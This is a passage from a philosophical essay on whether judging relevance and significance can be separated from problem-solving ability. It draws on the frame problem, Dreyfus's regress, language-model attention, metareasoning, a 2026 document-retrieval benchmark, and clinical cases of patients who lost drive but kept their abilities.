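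When no question is fixed, a new test of success may change whose wishes are satisfied. Simon remarks that leaking roofs did not greatly disturb the architect Frank Lloyd Wright, though they presumably disturbed the people living under them. An architect who gives up a dry living room for a bolder roof makes a judgment of significance, and skill in design cannot show that the judgment was correct for the family. The trade-off between armour and speed was a judgment of the same kind. In such work, framing the problem is both an exercise of ability and a judgment of significance, and the two are hard to separate because the designer decides what counts as success while working on the solution.

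For open-ended tasks, this counts against separating significance from ability in the model. A theory of how architects design houses well has to explain how they find out what matters to the client, or it cannot explain how they resolve conflicts between requirements. This does not mean the architect must care. An architect indifferent to the family's comfort could still ask good questions, learn that they hate the damp, and give them a sound roof.

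## Judging what is relevant while solving a problem

To build that sound roof, the architect has to notice that leaves from a nearby oak will clog the gutters, but can ignore the colour of the neighbour's car. A fact or a step is *relevant* if it bears on a goal that is already in place. Picking out the relevant facts seems to be an ordinary part of solving a problem, but some philosophers have argued that only a being with concerns of its own can do it well. If they are right, significance still plays a part in solving a problem after somebody has fixed the goal.

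### What an action leaves unchanged

Researchers in artificial intelligence first met this difficulty as a nuisance in logical proofs. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that would prove a plan would reach its goal and then carry it out. The experimenter would supply the goal, and the program would derive subgoals from it. Their example was a proof that one person can get into conversation with another by looking up a telephone number and dialling it. The proof needed the extra assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With n actions and m changeable facts, a program might need m × n such assumptions.

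This is the *frame problem* in its original form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with a red object in a house. One rule gives the object's colour after somebody paints it, and another gives its position after somebody moves it. Suppose somebody paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. It follows logically that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. One can add a *frame axiom* that moving an object doesn't change its colour, and another that painting an object doesn't move it. But a program with 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need almost 100,000 such axioms.

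The obvious remedy is a general rule that actions leave things as they were unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express this rule, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion, and new evidence should sometimes remove the conclusion that nothing changed. McCarthy developed *circumscription*, a form of reasoning that assumes as few abnormal events as the known facts allow. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott found a case where simple versions go wrong. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. We expect the man to die, but a program that only minimizes abnormal events can just as well conclude that the gun unloaded itself during the wait and the man survived, since each story contains one such event.

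Later methods avoid this. Raymond Reiter's method uses one sentence for each property, listing everything that can change it. For example, an object is blue after an action if the action painted it blue, or if it was blue before and the action did not give it another colour. A thousand properties then need a thousand sentences. If the designer later remembers that objects can fall into paint, he or she needs to amend only the sentence about colour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logical problem is now "more-or-less solved".

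The solution depends on someone having already chosen a sensible vocabulary. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. By this definition, turning on the fridge changes every particle in the universe, so the rule that actions change very little is false. Nobody would design a robot to track fridgeons, but leaving them out is a decision about framing that the designer makes before the robot starts to reason.

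McCarthy and Hayes also saw a related difficulty that better bookkeeping does not remove. The telephone plan fails if somebody has torn out the page with the number, if the caller is blind, or if the person at the other end suddenly falls ill. One can always think of another way for it to fail, so a program can't check them all.

### Three robots and a bomb

Dennett extended the term "frame problem" to cover the general problem of using the right knowledge at the right time. His *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) introduces it with a story about a robot, R1, which learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but has not worked out that moving the wagon will move the bomb too.

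The designers next build R1D1, which deduces the consequences of its plans. It has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels, when the bomb goes off. Their third robot, R2D1, labels each consequence as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of items to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

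Better knowledge would not have saved these robots. Dennett imagines R1D1 with perfect probabilities for every effect of its actions, including 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. R1D1 would still have to find the figure about the bomb among all the others in time. Giving a logical system extra axioms about relevance would not help either. Marvin Minsky pointed out that the system would still derive all the useless conclusions, and would also derive statements about how irrelevant they were. Dennett says the designers need a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows".

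The bomb's movement is relevant because R1 is trying to keep a battery intact. A robot ordered to clear the room of explosives could have carried out R1's plan and succeeded. The encyclopedia entry makes the same point with a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is ready to fill, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf underneath is clear.

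Fodor doubted that anyone could determine in advance what is relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* defines a system as *informationally encapsulated* to the extent that it cannot use information stored elsewhere while processing its inputs. Fodor thought the systems that settle what people believe are not encapsulated, because any belief may turn out to bear on any other, as in science. He called the frame problem an engineer's view of "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Fast access to a large memory does not solve it. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but somebody must first suspect that both are relevant.

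In 2000 Fodor went further and argued that classical computation could not explain such thinking even in principle. The thought that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates a plan to sail to Chicago, but not a plan to drive there. A classical computer responds only to the form of a mental symbol, which stays the same whatever plan the symbol is part of. So, Fodor argued, the symbol's form can't determine how much the thought complicates a plan. Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, reply that this argument defeats itself. Fodor assumes that a fixed feature of a thought must complicate every plan equally, which does not follow from his own definitions. A key's shape is fixed too, yet the key opens one door and not another. This refutes the argument from form, but Ludwig and Schneider distinguish that argument from the problem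 of relevance, which remains.

### Dreyfus's regress

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had already argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that a computer's search for relevant facts could never end. He used an example that another philosopher, Charles Taylor, had elaborated. Someone betting on a horse race usually looks at the horse's age, its past performance and its jockey. But if the jockey's mother has just died, the bettor should choose another horse. A computer might store the fact that bereaved people often do badly at their work, but nobody would have labelled this fact "horse racing". If the computer instead retrieved everything connected with jockeys, men and horses, it would also retrieve irrelevant facts, such as facts about centaurs.

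A computer could use the context to narrow the search. A knife means one thing in a kitchen and another in an operating theatre or a fight, so a machine that recognises the kitchen can interpret the knife. But it has to recognise the kitchen by its relevant features, and what makes those features relevant is some broader context. One can set out the argument as follows:

1. Facts have no fixed relevance. Whether a fact is relevant depends on the context.
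2. A computer can take account of the context only by applying rules that identify contexts by their features.
3. Before using such a rule, the computer must establish that the rule suits the present situation.
4. To establish this, it must recognise a broader context by the relevant features of that context, which requires a further rule.
5. The computer cannot act on a judgment of relevance until it has completed this series of steps.
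6. The series has no end, so the computer never gets to act on such a judgment.

Dreyfus concluded that people must do something else. Taylor describes a man who finds himself among thugs. Being anxious already means seeing menace in the bulge in somebody's pocket, so the man doesn't first feel anxious and then search for facts that bear on his safety. A person betting on a race sees it as a struggle that may go wrong, so news of a death stands out, whereas news that the jockey's second cousin has become a dogcatcher does not. On this view, people's concerns determine which facts they notice. Dreyfus traced such concerns to bodily needs, and some later writers hold that relevance exists only for living things.

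Taylor convincingly describes what noticing danger is like, but he doesn't explain how the noticing happens. Dennett compares philosophers who stop at this point to people who explain a magician's trick by saying that he doesn't really saw the lady in half, he just makes it look that way. Explaining how the bulge came to stand out requires a mechanism, and a mechanism that works in people might also work in something that has no concerns.

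### Shortcuts that run without permission

The simplest reply denies premise 3. When Turing's first machine is in state b and reads a blank square, it moves right. It does not consult another table to find out whether this row of its own table applies. Every digital computer ultimately works like this, so the regress must stop somewhere in any computer that does anything. A system can apply a *heuristic*, or rule of thumb, in the same way, without justifying its use each time.

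Dreyfus anticipated this reply. He wrote that if the lowest rules need no instructions for their use, we might as well say that skilled behaviour needs none at any level. This is a fair objection to psychologists who inferred that every skill must depend on unconscious instructions, but it doesn't show that a machine with unjustified shortcuts will do badly.

Whether a system does badly depends on where its shortcuts stop the search for relevant facts. McDermott recommended the "sleeping dog" strategy, in which a robot updates only the facts it knows it has changed and assumes the rest are the same. A robot that takes a cup from the cupboard then records the cup's new position without checking for a spoon inside. This is usually sensible, but occasionally there is a spoon in the cup and the robot loses track of it.

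Wheeler (2008) argues in *Cognition in Context* that shortcuts only postpone the problem. If a system uses a shortcut everywhere, there is no reason to expect the facts it skips to be the irrelevant ones. If it uses the shortcut only where appropriate, it needs a way to tell where that is, and premise 3 applies again. The second half of this dilemma is sound, but in the first half Wheeler overlooks the possibility that evolution, a designer or long practice has fitted the shortcut to the world. Such a shortcut may skip mostly irrelevant facts even though the system using it cannot explain why.

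In the 1970s, Minsky and Roger Schank proposed giving machines a stock of stereotyped situations and what to expect in them. Dennett found that such programs did well when events followed the stereotype, but otherwise behaved like insects repeating a fixed routine. Their designers then had to add a provision for each new surprise. People also rely on routines and get stuck, but they check their progress as they go and learn from the results. Machines should therefore be held to the standard of fallible human judgment, and to meet it they must acquire new routines without waiting for their designers.

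### Learned attention

Dreyfus left that possibility open in 1972. He said his argument applied to programs that started with adult intelligence, and that nobody yet knew whether a "child computer" could begin with simple responses and learn to reach that level. He doubted it, because he suspected that learning requires the same grasp of the situation as mature thought.

Today's language models did learn to judge what is relevant, mostly through a mechanism called *attention*, which casts doubt on premise 2. For each word it processes, the network uses numbers adjusted during training to calculate a score for every earlier word in the text. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives weights that add up to 1. Suppose the network is processing "knife" in a sentence about an operation, and the earlier words "surgeon", "asked" and "the" score 3, 1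 and 0. Their weights are then 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so "surgeon" has by far the most influence on how the network represents "knife". In a recipe, "onion" might have the most influence instead.

The network does the same arithmetic whether the context is an operation, a recipe or a fight. The context is part of the input, so the network needs no prior rule for deciding which context it is in. One may still call the whole calculation a rule, but it does not start the regress, because only a rule that suits some situations and not others does that. Language models handle changes of context that no programmer listed, which is strong evidence against premise 2.

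In its standard form, attention compares every word with every earlier one, whereas Dennett thought a solution must ignore most of the available information. Each comparison takes only a few multiplications, while R1D1 spent a whole proof on each irrelevant fact. But the number of comparisons roughly quadruples when the text doubles in length, and a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. For a very large collection of documents, something else must select what the model reads.

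### When more thinking is worth it

Premise 5 requires the computer to finish judging relevance before it acts. A person with a train to catch would never accept this. *Metareasoning* is reasoning about how to reason, such as deciding what to think about and when to stop. Its standard theory comes from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who in 1991 treated each step of thought as an action with a price. The *value of a computation* is the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of the computation:

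value of c = (expected value of the action chosen after c) − (expected value of the action chosen now) − (cost of c)

A program that bets on races might calculate an expected profit of £10 from backing the horse that Smith will ride and £8 from backing a rival. Looking for news about Smith would cost £1 in time and electricity. There is an 80 per cent chance of good news, which would raise the estimate for Smith's horse to £17.50, and a 20 per cent chance of bad news, which would lower it to a loss of £20. The weighted average of these estimates is still £10, but after bad news the program would switch to the rival, with its expected profit of £8. The search therefore raises the expected profit to 0.8 × £17.50 + 0.2 × £8 = £15.60, a gain of £5.60, or £4.60 after the cost of the search.

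Now suppose the program could also check the state of the track, which would move the estimate for Smith's horse to either £9 or £11. The check would make the forecast more accurate, but the program would back the same horse either way, so any resources spent on the check would be wasted. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of Russell and Wefald's chapter, gives two reasons not to perform a computation. Either it uses more resources than its result is worth, or it cannot make a difference. Both reasons apply to R1D1's proof about the colour of the walls.

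The theory defines relevance exactly, but the value of a computation is hard to calculate. The betting program had to know how likely bad news was and how it would change the odds before it looked. Considering one step at a time can also mislead it. Bad news about the track might lower the estimate for Smith's horse to £9, and bad news about the horse's health might then lower it to £5. The first check could not change the bet by itself, so a program that looks only one step ahead would never reach the second. A program that considers every possible sequence of checks avoids this mistake, but may use more computation choosing checks than carrying them out. Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation that has a value and uses resources, which threatens a new regress.

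In practice, the designer ends the regress with an approximation. A program may look one step ahead, or it may learn from earlier problems which computations tend to help. Metareasoning therefore needs a shortcut that the program uses without checking, so it too relies on denying premise 3. This seems acceptable, because a rough estimate that takes almost no computation can still keep a robot from proving irrelevant theorems about wallpaper.

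The calculation also depends on how much is at stake. If every sum in the example except the £1 price of the search were a tenth as large, the search would improve the decision by only 56 pence and would not be worth buying. When thinking takes time or money, a trivial question deserves less attention than an important one, unlike in the corridor, where thinking took neither. A theory of how well an agent solves problems then has to include how much the goal is worth compared with the agent's time. Significance therefore plays a small part in solving the problem, but only as a number that whoever sets the goal can supply with it.

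### Looking for Dracula's victims

*Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light et al., 2026) tests how well language models find relevant material in collections too large to read at once. One example question is how many people Dracula killed on his voyage to England and during his stay there, and who they were. Bram Stoker's novel consists of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings whose writers often don't understand what they are seeing. A newspaper reports an unidentified corpse lashed to the helm of a ship, and the captain's log ends with his plan to tie his own hands to the wheel. Each document shows why the other is relevant, which is the kind of mutual dependence that worried Dreyfus.

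Their system, R3Con, deals with the dependence by reading every document twice. A language model first summarises what each document contributes to the question, then rereads each one alongside the first-round summaries of all the others. In the first-round summary of the captain's log, he survives the last entry but expects to die, while the second-round summary records his death at the helm. The model then designs a structure for the information, such as a table of victims with causes of death, and fills it in from the original documents. Finally, an agent that writes programs works out the answer. R3Con found all 13 victims, which none of the nine rival systems did. One rival read about the deaths on the ship before it had information connecting them with Dracula, and by the time it did, the deaths were no longer in its memory.

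Theologitis and colleagues then used two sets of test questions. CorpusQA requires combining facts from hundreds of documents about education, finance and real estate. Loong uses research papers, financial reports and legal cases. Nearly all the systems ran on the same mid-sized model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The percentages of correct answers were:

| System | CorpusQA | Loong |
|---|---|---|
| R3Con | 70.6 | 37.4 |
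| R3Con without the two rounds of summaries | 52.6 | 24.0 |
| R3Con without the structuring step | 63.2 | 33.0 |
| StructRAG, which picks a structure to suit the question | 50.8 | 23.7 |
| CodeAgent, which writes programs to explore the documents | 23.7 | 29.0 |
| HippoRAG2, which builds a graph before it sees the question | 10.9 | 10.1 |

On CorpusQA, R3Con also scored 71 per cent against 70 for Claude Code, a commercial agent running on the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5, and cost $439 against $1,625. The one-point lead means little, but matching the stronger model at about a quarter of the price is impressive. On Loong, R3Con beat its best rival by only 2.5 points on questions that require finding a single fact, but by 8.9 points on those that require a chain of evidence. For most of Loong's questions, no system gave a correct answer.

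Removing the relevance rounds lowered performance on CorpusQA by 18 points, while removing the structure lowered it by 7. Judging relevance is evidently a large part of capability on such tasks, and a system can get better at it by changing its procedure without changing the model. The procedure starts with a poor judgment of what is relevant and uses it to reach a better one. It stops after two rounds because its designers set that number, so the judgment need not be final.

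### Where the question came from

None of these systems needed a concern of its own to judge relevance. A fact is relevant to a goal if considering it would change how well the agent pursues that goal. Working this out may take a lot of work, and nobody can always do it exactly, but the goal and the state of the world determine which facts are relevant. If the question is what cargo Dracula's ship was carrying, different lines of the same log become relevant.

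Dreyfus had a deeper objection, that people often have no definite goal from which to derive relevance. A man who falls in love did not need that particular woman beforehand. He discovers what he needed by finding it, and many things in his life then take on a new importance. The physicist Satosi Watanabe, whom Dreyfus quotes, allowed that a machine can pursue an objective as well as a person can once somebody has set it, but thought it "can never get at the source from which this utility is derived". Neither of them proved this, so "never" is too strong. Still, the claim concerns how final goals arise, and skill at judging relevance is not evidence for or against it. R3Con would search the novel in the same way for a scholar or a bored student, and nobody could tell from its 13 correct names why the person wanted them.

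## People who keep their abilities but lose self-set goals

R3Con does nothing until somebody asks it a question, and a few people with brain injuries are much the same. They can talk, remember and reason when someone else prompts them, but left alone they may sit for hours without doing anything or, by their own account, thinking anything. They are the nearest human counterparts to Turing's disciplined man, who sank into a coma when his orders ran out. Their remaining abilities are evidence of how much a person can still do after they stop setting goals.

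### Waiting for a light

The neurologist Dominique Laplane first described the condition in Paris in 1981 and named it "loss of psychic autoactivation", according to Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M*. His first patient was a businessman who suffered brain damage after a wasp sting. *Understanding Consciousness & The Brain* reports that this man did almost nothing all day but could play bridge at a high level if somebody prompted him. He was surprised by his inactivity but not bored by it. Another patient lay in bed for half an hour with an unlit cigarette between his lips and explained that he was waiting for a light. A third stood stuck with his hands on a lawn mower for 45 minutes, but could move as soon as his son told him to. Mr. M, who stopped swimming and came within seconds of drowning, told his family that he "just didn't want to swim anymore".

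Such patients usually have damage on both sides of the brain in the *basal ganglia*, clusters of nerve cells below the cortex that form circuits with the frontal lobes. These include the caudate nucleus and the lentiform nucleus, which consists of the putamen and the pallidum. In 1989 Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues reported on eight patients who had lost their drive but kept their intellectual abilities. Poisoning or lack of oxygen had damaged their lentiform nuclei, especially the pallidum. Brain scans of seven of them also showed low activity in the front part of the frontal lobes, so the injury affected areas well beyond the dead tissue.

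Such damage often does not cause the condition. *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia* (1994) reviewed 240 published cases and found abulia, a general loss of initiative, in 28 per cent of those with caudate damage and 10 per cent of those with lentiform nucleus damage.

In 1988, two French neurologists first reported one of the clearest cases, a 60-year-old university professor who had suffered tiny strokes in both caudate nuclei. He had been very energetic and sometimes started work at three in the morning. After the strokes he had to force himself to get up, ate "by principle" and did things only because he ought to. He still taught occasionally, as a routine, and went to board meetings, where he never spoke first. With his neurologist he sat motionless and silent until the first question, which he answered briefly and sensibly. When asked what he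 had been thinking about while he waited, he always answered "nothing". In seven years he never complained and never seemed sad, bored or anxious, so depression is an unlikely explanation.

The professor's memory and concentration were normal and his general intelligence was high. His one marked failure was on the Wisconsin card sorting test, in which people have to discover whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number when they are told only "right" or "wrong" after each attempt. After 50 attempts he had not found the first rule. In most tests, people are told what to do at each step, but in this one they have to come up with one guess after another. His failure may therefore come from the same disorder as his silence, although people with frontal damage often fail this test for other reasons.

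### When drive comes back

The professor did not improve, but a younger man did, and his recovery allows a comparison of the same person before and after. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide whose circulation had collapsed after a heroin overdose. After a 15-day coma, he neither spoke nor began any activity unless somebody prompted him, and he described complete mental emptiness. Drugs did not help. Three years later, he was choosing films to watch, going shopping and dreaming again. On a clinical scale, his loss of drive and emotional indifference had both improved by about 75 per cent since the fifteenth month.

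Riveros and colleagues gave him a long series of tests at both times. Some of the results were:

| Test | Expected score | After 15 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices (completing unfamiliar patterns) | 100 | 99 | 92 |
| Verbal intelligence scale | 100 | 79 | 84 |
| Words recalled after a delay, without hints | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| Words produced from a given category | 23 | 8 | 15 |
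| Words produced from a given letter | 16 | 3 | 9 |
| Sorting rules found in a card test | 5 | 2 | 3 |

LD's reasoning about patterns was average when he had hardly any drive, and it did not improve when his drive returned. His memory remained poor, and he still needed help to plan anything complicated. Riveros and colleagues conclude that motivation and cognition depend on partly separate circuits. They attribute motivation to the lower part of the basal ganglia, which the damage had largely spared, and planning and similar skills to the upper part, where the damage was worst.

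The table also contains some evidence against a clean split between ability and drive. LD's scores on word-production tests roughly doubled or more as his drive returned, and in these tests nobody prompts the person between words. Measuring ability also requires some drive from the person being tested. Four months after the overdose, LD showed so little initiative that the examiners could complete only part of their tests.

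### Whether anything still mattered to them

People who start nothing may have stopped wanting things, or they may still want things but be unable to act on those wants. *Disconnecting force from money*, a 2008 experiment, used a hand grip to try to distinguish these possibilities. In one task, people squeezed as hard as they were told to. In the other, squeezing harder earned them a larger share of a sum of money, and the sum varied. Thirteen patients with loss of self-activation followed the instructions about as well as thirteen people with Parkinson's disease. Larger sums also produced a stronger electrical response in the skin of the patients with loss of self-activation, a common sign of emotional arousal. But unlike the Parkinson's group, they didn't squeeze harder for larger sums.

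If the skin response is a fair guide, the money still meant something to these patients, but its value no longer affected how hard they tried. They are therefore poor examples of separation in the agent, which requires that nothing matter to the agent. Other patients fit even less well. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes people who know what they want to do and talk readily about their plans, but cannot begin. *Spared and impaired cognitive abilities after bilateral frontal damage*, by Brazzelli, Colombo and colleagues, reports on a woman, PG, whose only self-motivated activities were eating and playing games. She had fewer goals than before, but those that remained were strong.

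The French neurologists also described a former policeman, who came closer to indifference than the professor did. He could go more than a day without asking for food, and he ate dishes he had always disliked with the same apparent satisfaction as his favourites. He showed no concern about his own condition or his relatives. But he answered the neurologists' questions, so other people's requests could still prompt him to act.

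Doctors now class milder losses of this kind as forms of *apathy*, a lasting reduction in activity directed at goals. Apathy affects about 40 per cent of people with Parkinson's disease, according to *Neuropsychiatric disorders in Parkinson's disease*, a 2025 review that counts loss of self-activation as one of four types of apathy. In *A Cognitive-Behavioral Model of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* (2024), apathy can arise when a person does not think of anything to do, decides that nothing is worth the effort, gives up too soon, or fails to learn which choices were worthwhile.

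Failures of valuation can have different causes that produce the same behavior. Suppose somebody gives a walk a value of 5 and the effort it takes a weight of 3, so they go. They will stay at home if illness lowers the value to 2 or raises the weight of the effort to 6. *Apathy and effort‐based decision‐making in Alzheimer's disease and subjective cognitive impairment* (2024) mentions evidence for both weaker responses to reward and stronger responses to effort. Armstrong and Mindermann's coffee drinker posed the same difficulty, but here a researcher can vary the reward and the effort separately, assuming that people weigh one against the other.

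People may remain inactive even when surrounded by things they like. *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* (2019) observed people with a form of frontal-lobe dementia in a room stocked with their favourite food, drinks, magazines and music. They still explored the room less than one would expect. The researchers could not tell from this alone whether the patients had lost interest in the objects or the ability to turn interest into action.

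### Clever people who could not run their affairs

Damage to the frontal lobes can instead leave people active but bad at choosing and organising what they do. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described EVR, an accountant who had lost tissue from the lower and inner parts of both frontal lobes during surgery for a brain tumour. He scored in the superior range on intelligence tests, and standard neurological examinations found little wrong with him. But he went bankrupt in a reckless business venture, lost one job after another and divorced twice. He could spend hours choosing a restaurant, comparing menus, seating and atmosphere. Because his test results were so good, some people thought he was faking.

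Eslinger and Damasio compared EVR with patients who had damage higher up on the inner surface of the frontal lobes or on the outer surface. These patients did not show the same changes in motivation and social behaviour, which suggests that the location of the injury mattered.

When Damasio and Jeffrey Saver later gave EVR stories about awkward social and moral situations, he could propose solutions and foresee consequences as well as healthy people could. He slightly resembles Dung's imaginary professor of ethics, who gives excellent advice but is unmoved by it. EVR could apparently judge what mattered in a story and still fail to use such judgments when he had to choose a business partner or a place to eat, so his troubles don't show that he had lost the ability to make them.

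Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, found a way to test for failures of everyday organisation. They studied three people with head injuries affecting the front of the brain, who all did well on tests of perception, language and intelligence. In the *Six Elements Test*, a person has 15 minutes for six simple jobs, such as doing sums, writing down the names of pictures and dictating a description of a route. Nobody can finish them all in that time, and the early items earn more points, so the best plan is to do a little of each. In the *Multiple Errands Test*, the patients went to a shopping street near their London hospital. They had to buy a brown loaf and a few other things and collect information to write on a postcard, while spending as little as possible and following other rules.

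Each job was easy, but all three patients had severe difficulty with both tests compared with healthy people of similar age and intelligence. They typically spent too long on one job and neglected the others. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They argue that the patients formed intentions normally but could not bring them back to mind later unless something in front of them served as a reminder. On this account, the patients had goals and cared about them but lacked the skill of managing several goals over time, which is part of capability.

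The most direct evidence about open-ended problems comes from PF, an architect with damage to the right side of the frontal cortex, whom Vinod Goel and Jordan Grafman described in 2000. They asked him to redesign their laboratory space and gave the same task to an architect of similar age and education. The other architect explored what the laboratory needed, made sketches and developed them into a detailed plan. PF also explored the laboratory's needs, using his professional knowledge skilfully, but he did not start designing until two-thirds of the session had passed. He produced three unconnected design fragments, developed none of them and never reached the details.

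Difficulty like PF's also appears outside architecture. In earlier work, Goel, Grafman and their co-workers asked ten patients with frontal damage and ten healthy people to plan a young couple's finances. The patients could handle individual steps but had trouble organising the whole, and they usually stopped with many goals unmet. Research published in 2023 found that people with damage near the front tip of the right frontal lobe did badly at this kind of realistic planning but performed normally on puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi. They tended to settle on concrete details too early.

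These results strengthen the case that working on an unclear problem takes abilities that well-defined puzzles do not measure. They are weaker evidence that significance is separate from capability. The instructions stated the couple's wish for financial security. PF had learned what the laboratory needed, but knowing what mattered to others did not enable him to produce a design.

### How intelligent the patients really were

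Everything so far depends on the claim that the patients' intelligence was intact. *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (Duncan, Burgess and Emslie, 1995) challenged that claim by questioning what kind of intelligence the usual tests measure. The Wechsler scale, which most clinics used, gives a lot of weight to vocabulary and general knowledge that people acquired long before their injury. *Fluid intelligence* is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, such as finding the rule behind a series of shapes. Patients with frontal damage and superior Wechsler scores scored 20 to 60 points lower on a test of fluid intelligence. Someone who scored 130 on the Wechsler scale could score between 70 and 110 on the fluid intelligence test.

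This objection is serious. If frontal damage impairs general problem solving, a patient who can't organise a shopping trip may simply be less capable, and the high scores of people like EVR may partly reflect what they already knew. The objection applies less clearly to LD, whose score at fifteen months was almost exactly average on Raven's matrices, a standard test of fluid intelligence.

Researchers have since asked how much of the other deficits a loss of fluid intelligence explains. They compare patients with healthy people after adjusting statistically for fluid intelligence, to see whether two people with the same score for novel reasoning would still differ on a task such as sorting cards. In *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, Roca, Parr and colleagues found that no deficit in card sorting remained after this adjustment. In *The relationship between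 executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia*, Roca, Manes and colleagues (2014) found the same for two more tests, one in which people produce words and one in which they connect letters and numbers in alternation.

*The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in multiple sclerosis* (2020), which summarises this series of studies, reports that deficits in multitasking and in understanding other people's thoughts remained after the adjustment. The errand tests are multitasking tests, so Shallice and Burgess's result probably reflects more than a general loss of reasoning. The paper also reports new data on 36 people with multiple sclerosis, who had lower fluid intelligence than 42 healthy people but did not differ from them in multitasking. If multitasking depended only on fluid intelligence, one would expect the people with multiple sclerosis to do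 worse at it, although a mild deficit could go unnoticed in a group of this size.

Some researchers dispute even the first half of this account. In *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* (2018), patients with frontal damage scored 0.46 standard deviations below healthy people in fluid intelligence but 1.30 below them in word production. Adjusting for fluid intelligence did not remove the gap in word production. *Fluency and rule breaking behaviour in the frontal cortex* (2020) also denies that word production can be explained by fluid intelligence alone.

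Researchers also disagree about whether frontal damage is especially harmful to fluid intelligence. *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* (2019) calls the matter controversial, partly because one group compared 80 patients with frontal damage with 80 who had damage elsewhere in the brain and found no special deficit on a matrix test. In *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*, Woolgar, Parr and colleagues suggest that comparing whole lobes may hide the losses because they come from particular regions of the frontal and parietal lobes. For *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (2022), Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues tested 227 patients with strokes or tumours, and the magazine Lab Manager reports that those with damage to the right frontal lobe were the most affected.

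Duncan's objection is therefore a reason for caution about EVR and similar patients, whose intelligence was less intact, or at least less certainly intact, than their scores suggested, but it does not invalidate the errand results.

### From two failures to two mechanisms

In neuropsychology, a patient who fails one task but does normally on another shows a *dissociation*. One patient proves little, because the failed task may be harder. A *double dissociation* rules out that explanation by adding a second patient with the opposite pattern. Riveros and colleagues cite a patient with damage to the lower pallidum who had a disorder of behaviour but did normally on executive tests, which measure skills such as planning and switching between tasks. Another patient, with damage to the upper pallidum, failed executive tests but retained self-activation.

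Drive and planning may be distinct contributions to nearly everything people do, so even this evidence does not entail that the brain has one part for setting goals and another for reaching them. A car with a weak engine may cruise on a level road but fail on a steep hill, while a car stuck in first gear climbs the hill but can't keep up on the motorway. The two failures show that at least two things contribute to driving, but not that cars have one part for hills and another for motorways, since every car needs both its engine and its gearbox on both roads.

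The clinical cases are also few, and doctors published many of them because the contrast between lost drive and preserved ability was so striking. They would have been less likely to report a patient who lost both. LD's injury was also diffuse, as Riveros and colleagues acknowledge.

A more basic difficulty is that the examiner supplies the goal. The tests show that the professor could work for a few minutes towards a goal set by the neurologist, who was waiting for an answer. They could not show whether he could still do original research, which requires months of unprompted effort. They also did not measure whether he could tell a promising question in his field from a dull one, so his case provides no evidence on separation in performance.

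The professor had also acquired his knowledge during decades when his work mattered a great deal to him, and his abilities may have outlasted his interest. Testing whether ability can *develop* without normal goal-setting requires people who were injured very early in life. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Damasio and colleagues described two adults with normal basic cognitive abilities who had suffered frontal damage before they were 16 months old. One, a young woman, made no plans for her future, did not look for work and could not keep the jobs that others arranged for her.

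Unlike people who suffer such damage as adults, both patients also reasoned poorly about social and moral questions. EVR could still say what a person in a story ought to do, presumably because he had learned it before his operation, whereas these two seem never to have learned it properly. They developed ordinary intelligence despite their difficulty setting long-term goals, but not an ordinary understanding of what matters to other people. Neither was indifferent to everything, since both wanted plenty of things in the moment.

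## Whether things can matter only to living systems

The former policeman who could go more than a day without asking for food would still have died without it, whether or not he minded. On one view of life, this is enough to make food matter to him. Losing every game, by contrast, would not damage a chess program. People who hold this view conclude that a system can have problems only if it has something at stake, and that only living systems do. If they are right, a computer has no problems of its own, even when it solves problems for people.

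### Sugar and the bacterium

In the early 1970s two Chilean biologists, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, proposed that a living thing is a system that continually produces itself. They named this *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for self-making. A cell uses food to make a membrane and enzymes, the proteins that speed up its chemical reactions. The membrane holds the enzymes together, and the enzymes help make more membrane and more enzymes. Unlike a car factory, a cell makes its own machinery. If the process breaks down, the cell falls apart.

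Varela later helped develop *enactivism*, the view that a creature's needs and actions partly determine the world it deals with. A standard example is a bacterium that swims towards higher concentrations of sugar. A chemist can describe the sugar completely without mentioning food, because sugar is food only for something whose metabolism can use it. The philosopher Evan Thompson, who wrote *The Embodied Mind* (1991) with Varela and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, argues from this that a living system has norms, meaning that some conditions are good for its continued existence and others are bad, whatever any observer wants.

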